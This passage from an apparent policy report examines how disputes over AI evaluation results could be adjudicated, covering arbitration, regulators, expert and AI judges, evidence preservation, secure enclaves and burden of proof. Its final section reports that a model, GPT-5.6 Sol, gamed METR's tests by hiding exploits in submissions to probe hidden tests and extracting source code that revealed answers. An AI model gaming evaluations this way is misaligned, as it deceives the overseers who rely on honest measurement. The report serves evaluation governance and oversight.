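A developer and an evaluator can put an arbitration clause in their next contract without waiting for any of these institutions. They would choose the arbitrators, or let an organisation such as WIPO's dispute centre appoint them, and give them whatever access the case required. Arbitration can be quick and produces an enforceable decision. It suits disputes over access, redactions and whether the evaluator kept to the agreed protocol. For a single technical question, such as whether the harness ran out of tokens, expert determination would usually be simpler.

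The main drawback of arbitration is secrecy. If a developer had proved in confidential arbitration that many FrontierMath problems contained errors, it would have won its case, but everyone else would have gone on using the faulty test. Laboratories correct shared errors by comparing results openly, and a private award makes that impossible. The award also doesn't bind other evaluators, regulators or the public, who may have more at stake than the two parties.

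Arbitrators can also disagree with each other, as they did over the same doping limits in the cases of Veerpalu and Sinkewitz. Outsiders know this because the decisions are public. AI contracts could require arbitrators to publish their reasoning, redacting only details that would reveal trade secrets or help an attacker.

### Regulators and courts

A regulator or court can impose its decision on a developer that never agreed to arbitration. It is the natural body to decide whether a release must wait, because that decision affects the public and requires public authority. The European Commission can order its own tests of a model.

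Veerpalu's case took more than two years from the blood test to the decision. A similar delay would be a serious problem for AI evaluations, because a frontier model could be obsolete by then. Courts reviewing a regulator's decision tend to defer on technical questions, so an error in the original test may remain uncorrected after several rounds of review.

Judges who do examine the science can improve it, as Judge Wolin did by limiting Barr's retesting. When the evidence is inconclusive, courts can still decide by ruling against the party with the burden of proof. In the dispute between 62% and 48%, the wider uncertainties put both results within range of the 50% threshold. On that evidence, the developer would probably win if the regulator had to prove that the model was dangerous, and probably lose if it had to prove that the model was safe itself. Lawmakers should therefore choose deliberately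 who bears the burden of proof, because that choice will decide many of the closest cases.

### Can experts or AI models judge reliably?

Each of these bodies would sometimes have to rely on expert judgement, especially about what a result means for risk. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how far AI safety experts agree with one another by asking experienced researchers to score research proposals on a five-point scale. Four people scored each set of proposals separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

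Estimated agreement between researchers rose from 53% before the discussions to 68% for revised judgements held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher with members of the other pair, so the increase wasn't simply due to two people compromising. The transcripts showed some real disagreements about whether a technique would work, and some cases where one person had misread the proposal. An adjudicating panel could copy this procedure with little effort by collecting separate written opinions before discussion.

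For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the benchmark's preference 77% of the time. A stricter comparison, limited to the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83%.

Agreement would probably be below 77% on disputed evaluations, because the benchmark leaves out pairs on which experts were unsure or saw little difference. An adjudicator can't leave out the hard cases, which are the ones most likely to reach it. If three judges who each matched the benchmark 77% of the time voted independently, their majority would match it about 87% of the time. The real gain would be smaller because experts in a small field tend to have similar training and assumptions.

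AI models did worse. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the experts' preferences on 60% of the pairs, and almost all the others were statistically close to chance. With 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result is weak evidence of skill. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

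These results don't rule the models out. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. If those 74 are part of the 92, it matched the experts on only about 4 of the other 18, which suggests a specific weakness in comparing answers to the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models making such comparisons give too much weight to how directly each answer addresses the question. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the humans had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable 5 had used few tokens and no web search. More effort might improve both the human and the model judgments.

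Choosing a promising research proposal is also different from checking a disputed test. AI judges agreed well with humans in the exercise by Singapore and Korea, where the questions were narrow and the evidence was in the logs. An adjudicator could reasonably use a model to search thousands of attempts for a leaked password or a missing file, and have a person confirm the results.

Using a model to decide the case would be much riskier. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six recent models, including the two that rank highest on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on tasks from its own work. Since the strongest models come from the developers, the judge would often be a product of one of the parties or of its competitor. Models also have smaller biases, such as favouring whichever report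 comes first, which Raza and colleagues address by presenting the two options in both orders and averaging the results.

### Objections to outside rulings

Developers can object that an adjudicator would expose their secrets. Brundage and colleagues answer that auditors can work at the company, on its monitored devices, and that companies already show sensitive information to isolated teams during mergers. Newer software can let outsiders test a model without either side seeing the other's confidential material. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried this software, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. For now, an adjudicator would probably have to work on the developer's premises, which protects the secrets but gives the developer some control over the conditions.

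Xinhua reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's bills because separate Californian rules could further fragment AI standards. OpenAI, by contrast, supported both bills and called for mandatory national requirements. The association's concern is reasonable, since a developer could win a dispute in one state and lose the same dispute in another. But it is a reason for several governments to recognise the same adjudicator. This may not require a binding treaty, since national metrology institutes accept each other's certificates without one.

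An adjudicator will occasionally get the answer wrong and delay a useful product, and a developer may fear this. But developers can also be right in a dispute, and at present they have no good way to prove it. In the passion fruit case, the official laboratory found its own error once a referee test was about to take place. A developer with a sound objection could use a ruling to clear its model, instead of leaving the public to choose between its word and the evaluator's.

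Evaluators have more to fear from the cost of a dispute. A large company could contest every unfavourable finding until a small non-profit evaluator ran out of money, or sue the evaluator over an honest result that hurt the company's share price. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors might therefore avoid the riskiest models. They recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, but oppose blanket immunity. A shared fund could cover the evaluator's costs, and the adjudicator could refuse cases where the difference in results would not affect any decision.

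An adjudicator can decide what the parties must do now without ending the scientific argument. Both parties can keep the right to publish, and the adjudicator can reopen the case if somebody finds an error, as the PTB did in its measurements of the kilogram. This addresses another objection evaluators could raise, that science shouldn't have a final judge. Cotra's case for publishing evidence so that other scientists can form their own opinions supports that objection.

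### Matching bodies to disputes

The ratings below are judgements based on each body's likely access, expertise and powers, and on the assumption that it has no stake in the result.

| Body | Was the test run correctly? | Did the method suit the claim? | What does the result mean for risk? | What must happen next? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Good, unless it ran the disputed test | Fair | Fair, with specialist advisers | Advice only, unless a law gives it more power |
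| Panel of evaluators | Good, if members use different methods | Fair, but members may share assumptions | Fair, and it can show how far experts disagree | No authority |
| Committee on methods | Poor, because it doesn't retest | Good, if it names one method for each claim | Poor | No authority |
| Audit oversight board | Fair, if it orders a second audit | Fair, through its standards | Poor | Can discipline the auditor |
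| Verification organisation | Fair, but the developer may have chosen it | Fair, if the state's standards are precise | Fair | Can alert prosecutors under the federal draft |
| Private arbitration or expert determination | Good, with technical experts and access | Good, if the contract states the claim | Poor, because the public has no part in it | Only what the contract allows |
| Regulator or court | Poor without outside experts | Fair, but often deferential | Fair, with expert evidence | Good, but slow |

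## How could a disputed AI result be preserved, retested and decided?

Any of the candidate bodies could follow the same procedure, but it would have to begin before any dispute, because much of the evidence from an AI test soon disappears. Just as a British food officer sets aside part of every formal sample in case a referee needs it, the two sides would have to set aside files after an AI test.

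### What to keep

| What to keep | What an adjudicator could check with it |
|---|---|
| The model checkpoint (its trained parameters on the day of the test), with any hidden instructions and filters | Whether both sides tested the same model |
| Harness code | Whether tools, memory or retries explain the gap |
| Settings, including token budget, randomness, hardware and serving software | Whether one side ran the model at a disadvantage |
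| Tasks and answer keys, with version numbers | Whether the questions were faulty |
| Full transcripts of every attempt, including abandoned ones | Whether the model cheated, or somebody left out inconvenient runs |
| Scoring decisions, with reasons | Whether the scorers applied the rule consistently |

The checkpoint is the hardest item to secure, because normally only the developer has it. Most evaluators reach the model through the developer's servers. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) explains that this makes results hard to repeat, because developers sometimes update a model without announcing it, and they withdraw old versions. One set of tests compared the March and June 2023 releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that accuracy at recognising prime numbers had changed by as much as 60%. Neither GPT-3.5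 release is still available, so outsiders can't repeat the work.

Michaelov and colleagues suggest that developers let users choose an exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable period and give assurances that users can trust. They know of no developer that does all of this. A contract with an evaluator could require much less, such as keeping one checkpoint until the deadline for raising a dispute.

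The adjudicator also needs to know that the checkpoint it receives is the one the evaluator tested. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, warn that a developer could use one version for tests and sell another. They compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the cars detected emissions tests partly from the position of the steering wheel. An AI developer wouldn't need to detect tests this way, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout.

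If both sides exchange hashes of their files on the day of the test, neither can later substitute another file undetected. A hash is a short string computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file but doesn't reveal its contents. However, a hash doesn't prove that the developer's servers were running the checkpoint it had hashed when they answered the evaluator's requests.

Current records fall well short of this. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. An adjudicator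 with only the published record could seldom find out why.

According to the National Law Review, New York's RAISE Act as first signed required developers to keep enough detail about their tests for a third party to replicate them. The law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists no such duty in the amended act. For five years, developers must keep the unredacted text of what they publish, but that text may not include the test harness or the transcripts.

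### Leaks and random variation

Rerunning a private test can make it unreliable for later models. When an evaluator sends questions to a model on the developer's servers, the developer can read them, and they could end up in a later model's training data. Some developers promise certain customers not to keep any data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. The creators of the ARC-AGI puzzles therefore tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set and kept their fully private set away from the company's servers.

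If the test questions leaked during a dispute, the ruling would still be sound as long as the checkpoint was already fixed, because the model can't learn from questions its developer sees afterwards. But the developer could train its next model on them, which would make the same questions unreliable for testing that model. An evaluator with a good private test might therefore accept an unfair rejection of its result rather than risk a leak during a retest.

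A rerun will also give a slightly different score even if nothing has changed. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by AI agents at the bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The score for the same model and harness varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation between runs exceeded 1.5 points even with the randomness setting at zero.

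*LLM-42* (2026) traces this remaining variation to rounding. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the total depends slightly on the order of addition, which can change with how the server groups its requests. Occasionally this changes a token, and the rest of the answer then differs from that point on. The LLM-42 system checks tokens before releasing them and goes back if it finds a mismatch. This could help a referee reproduce a particular run exactly, but that run would still be only one sample of what the model might do.

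The referee should therefore average several runs. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, nine runs give an average within about 1 point of the long-run score 95% of the time. More runs won't remove a score difference caused by using different harnesses.

### Verifying a run without exposing the model or the tests

A developer doesn't want to hand over its model, and an evaluator doesn't want to hand over its questions. They could avoid both by running the test in a *secure enclave*, a protected part of a computer chip. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory so that the company that owns the computer can't read it. It also produces an *attestation*, a signed hash of the software the enclave is running.

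The developer and the evaluator each check the attestation against the software they agreed on. They then send in the encrypted model and questions, and the enclave runs the test, releases the result and shuts down. Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer and believe that it won't collude with the computer's owner.

The first trials were small. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot by OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. They used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of data. The process took 28 minutes. Computation took just over one minute, and people spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the test.

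In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Their enclave had no graphics processor, so it produced about 2 tokens a second, compared with 202 on the ordinary set-up, and cost about 48 times as much per token. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a knowledge test, while the full version scored 58.9% on the ordinary set-up. A referee that had to compress a model to fit it into the enclave could therefore accidentally push the model's score below a threshold.

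Google DeepMind has since tried the method on a commercial model, in a pilot that Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Trask, Messing and colleagues loaded Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite into an enclave with a single Nvidia H100 graphics processor (*Double Blind Evals*, 2026). Staff at AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested it with prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark that no model had been exposed to. Singapore's institute tested the same model with its own private prompts.

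The protection was incomplete. AVERI couldn't inspect all the code because some of Google's software was proprietary, but it accepted the set-up anyway. It also had to trust the company whose model it was testing, because Google's services signed and verified the attestation on Google's cloud. That may be acceptable in a friendly pilot, but in a dispute the enclave should run on a cloud that neither side owns, and someone else should verify the attestation.

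Legal agreements and code review now take the most effort, and a standing contract could settle much of that in advance. Speed is no longer the main obstacle. Trask and colleagues report an overhead of under 5% on the H100, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that newer chips run protected models almost as fast as unprotected ones after tuning. The largest models still need many linked processors, which the pilots didn't test. The pilots also covered only prompts and answers, while many disputes are about agents that use tools over thousands of steps.

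Enclaves could also produce evidence for an appeal. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes a signed, timestamped record for public agencies that use AI to help score grant applications. It would link hashes of the application, the model and the scoring criteria to the result, so an appeal board could check that the agency used the model it had declared. A similar record for AI tests would show whether both sides tested the same checkpoint on the same questions. But as Bicakci stresses, attestation doesn't show that an evaluation was fair or correct, so it would still certify a run with a broken answer key.

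Other methods verify the model's answers after the run. With *DiFR* (2025), a checker replays the answers using the same random seed, and can detect within 300 tokens that a model has been compressed to 4-bit precision. The checker needs its own copy of the model, so this works best for open models. A zero-knowledge proof would show mathematically that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the model. In the work that *From Models to Services* (2026) surveys, the largest model has 13 billion parameters and a proof takes up to 15 minutes, which is far too slow for an agent test on a frontier model. An outsider with only the public interface to a closed model can do little more than compare its answers with earlier ones to see whether it has changed.

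A referee could settle most disputes without new technology if both sides trusted it with their secrets. Bucknall and colleagues suggest such an intermediary, though developers would have to give up some control. For now, an intermediary is probably more practical than new technology for agent tests.

### What to agree before the test

The two sides should agree on the terms before they have a result to defend. The table gives one possible set of terms for the earlier hypothetical test, in which the developer must add safeguards if its model solves at least 50% of 200 tasks.

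| Term | Possible agreement |
|---|---|
| Measurand | The share of the tasks that this checkpoint solves, averaged over competent laboratories' harnesses |
| Scoring rule | One attempt per task in each run; unfinished attempts and exploits of the test count as failures |
| Elicitation budget | 100 million tokens per attempt and two weeks of tuning on separate tasks |
| Reproducibility limit | A fixed figure from an earlier interlaboratory comparison |
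| Decision rule | Safeguards apply unless the results show with 95% confidence that the score is below 50% |
| Referee | The first available from a list of three that both sides have accepted |
| Retests | Nine runs per harness, all reported |
| Deadline | A ruling within 30 days |
| Publication | Scores and reasons in public, without the private questions or trade secrets |

The measurand in the table suits a claim about typical performance, but if the claim is about the most the model can do, the agreement should name the highest valid score as the measurand.

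The reproducibility limit, R, will be the hardest term to fill in because few AI tests have been through an interlaboratory comparison. Several evaluators could estimate R by running the test on an older open model, although a newer model might respond differently to their harnesses. An imperfect figure fixed in advance is better than one the parties negotiate when they know which value would help them.

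### Who has to prove what, and whether release waits

A developer can argue that whoever wants to restrict a model should have to justify the restriction. A delay costs money, and a careless evaluator could otherwise block a product by publishing a flawed result. The FRONTIER Act, an American bill from July 2026 that has not become law, would give developers some of this protection. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

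The public's case is that it would suffer the harm, while the developer holds most of the evidence. Release can also be irreversible, since nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. The EU's Code of Practice gives this case some support. In the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers that sign the Code recognise the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data don't yet allow a complete assessment, and agree to complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. These commitments don't determine which side prevails when two tests conflict, but they are hard to reconcile with releasing a model first and resolving a serious conflict later.

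Which side should have to prove its case probably depends on what the threshold triggers. In the hypothetical case, it triggers extra safeguards, so the developer could release the model with those safeguards on and remove them if it won the dispute. A few weeks of unnecessary safeguards is a fairly small and reversible burden, so it is reasonable to make the developer prove that it doesn't need them. A ban on release is a much larger burden, so the authority that wants one should have to justify it, and the ban should expire if the authority can't.

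A developer could wait for the order to expire, so the countdown should pause whenever the developer is late in handing over the checkpoint or the logs. An evaluator also shouldn't be able to prolong the restrictions by delaying.

### Deciding between 62% and 48%

With the files stored and the terms agreed, the adjudicator could proceed as follows.

1. Check that both sides used the same checkpoint and the same version of the tasks, and read the transcripts of tasks with different outcomes.
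2. Score the stored transcripts again under the agreed rule.
3. Compare the remaining difference with R.
4. If the difference exceeds R, have the referee run each side's harness on the stored checkpoint, and then its own.
5. Apply the decision rule.
6. Publish the ruling, with the checkpoint and the conditions it covers.

The first two steps require few resources and may settle the dispute, as they did when Singapore corrected its mathematics score in the joint testing pilot. Suppose they change nothing here, so the evaluator's score is still 62% and the developer's is still 48%. The next step then depends on how much results normally vary between competent laboratories. The table uses the fuel traders' rule that R is about 2.8 standard deviations, and ignores the smaller variation between runs.

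| | Standard deviation of 4 points | Standard deviation of 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| R | 11.2 points | 22.4 points |
| The 14-point difference | Exceeds R, so the referee retests | Within R, so the results count as agreeing |
| A single result shows the score is above 50% only if it is | above 56.6% | above 63.2% |
| A single result shows the score is below 50% only if it is | below 43.4% | below 36.8% |

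With a standard deviation of 4 points, the referee has to retest. If it gets close to 62% with the evaluator's harness and 48% with the developer's, neither side ran its test incorrectly, and the harnesses explain the gap. If it gets only 50% with the evaluator's harness, something probably went wrong in the evaluator's original run.

Suppose the referee reproduces both scores and then gets 60% with its own harness, which is within R of the evaluator's result but not of the developer's. If the agreement followed the fuel procedure and dropped the developer's score as the outlier, the average of the other two would be 61%, with a standard uncertainty of 2.8 points. That is clearly above the threshold, so the developer would have to keep the safeguards regardless of who had the burden of proof.

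With a standard deviation of 8 points, the results count as agreeing and their mean is 55%. The mean has a standard uncertainty of 5.7 points, so its 95% range is about 44% to 66%. If nothing else is known, there is roughly an 81% chance that the model's true score is above the 50% threshold. That would be enough for a court that decides on the balance of probabilities, but not for a regulator that has to show with 95% confidence that the score is above the threshold. Under the agreement in the table, the safeguards stay on because the developer hasn't shown that the score is below 50%.

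It seems odd that using R leads to fewer retests when tests are more variable. The adjudicator can use R to check whether two results differ by more than usual, but a safety decision also depends on which side of the threshold they fall. The agreement could require a retest whenever the two results are on opposite sides of the threshold, even if they are within R. In this example, a result of 63% or more from a third laboratory would show with 95% confidence that the model is above 50%. If the average stayed at 55%, showing this would take about seven laboratories in total.

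The ruling should apply only to the checkpoint and conditions the referee tested. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. If the developer retrained the model or gave it better tools, a ruling that it was below 50% would lapse.

### A dispute that a rerun can't settle

METR (2026) reported three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, ranging from about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures to over 270 hours if they counted as successes. Suppose OpenAI and METR had disagreed, with one insisting on the lowest figure and the other on the highest.

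The records would show that both figures came from the same model and the same transcripts. Scoring the transcripts again would reproduce the disagreement, because each side would apply its own rule. R wouldn't help either, since it describes how results vary between laboratories using the same method. The referee could rerun the tasks, but the model would probably cheat again, and someone would still have to decide how to count the new attempts.

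If the contract had adopted METR's standard rule, the adjudicator could hold that the official result was 11.3 hours. That would settle the scoring dispute, but the result might still be too weak to support a claim about the model, because METR endorsed none of the three figures. The adjudicator could reasonably rule that the test had produced no valid result.

Such a ruling should count as neither a pass nor a fail. A developer could otherwise benefit from a model that cheated too much to be measured, or an evaluator could block a release with a test that was easy to exploit. Any interim safeguards should stay in place for a fixed period while the evaluator repairs the test.

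The repairs would depend on how the model cheated. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests used to score its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The evaluator would have to block both methods, make its instructions clearer and replace any long tasks that it couldn't fix. It should then agree a scoring rule with the developer and retest the stored checkpoint.

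Meanwhile, if either side quotes one of the three figures as the model's time horizon, it should also give the other two and explain why they differ. Anyone who needs a decision sooner would have to rely on other evidence, as METR did when it used OpenAI's benchmark scores. In a real dispute, the adjudicator should check such scores, because one of the parties supplied them.

The cheating should stay on the record as a separate finding, because METR observed it directly, whichever time horizon is correct. If the evaluator can't produce a working test by the deadline, the interim safeguards should lapse unless the cheating or other evidence justifies keeping them.
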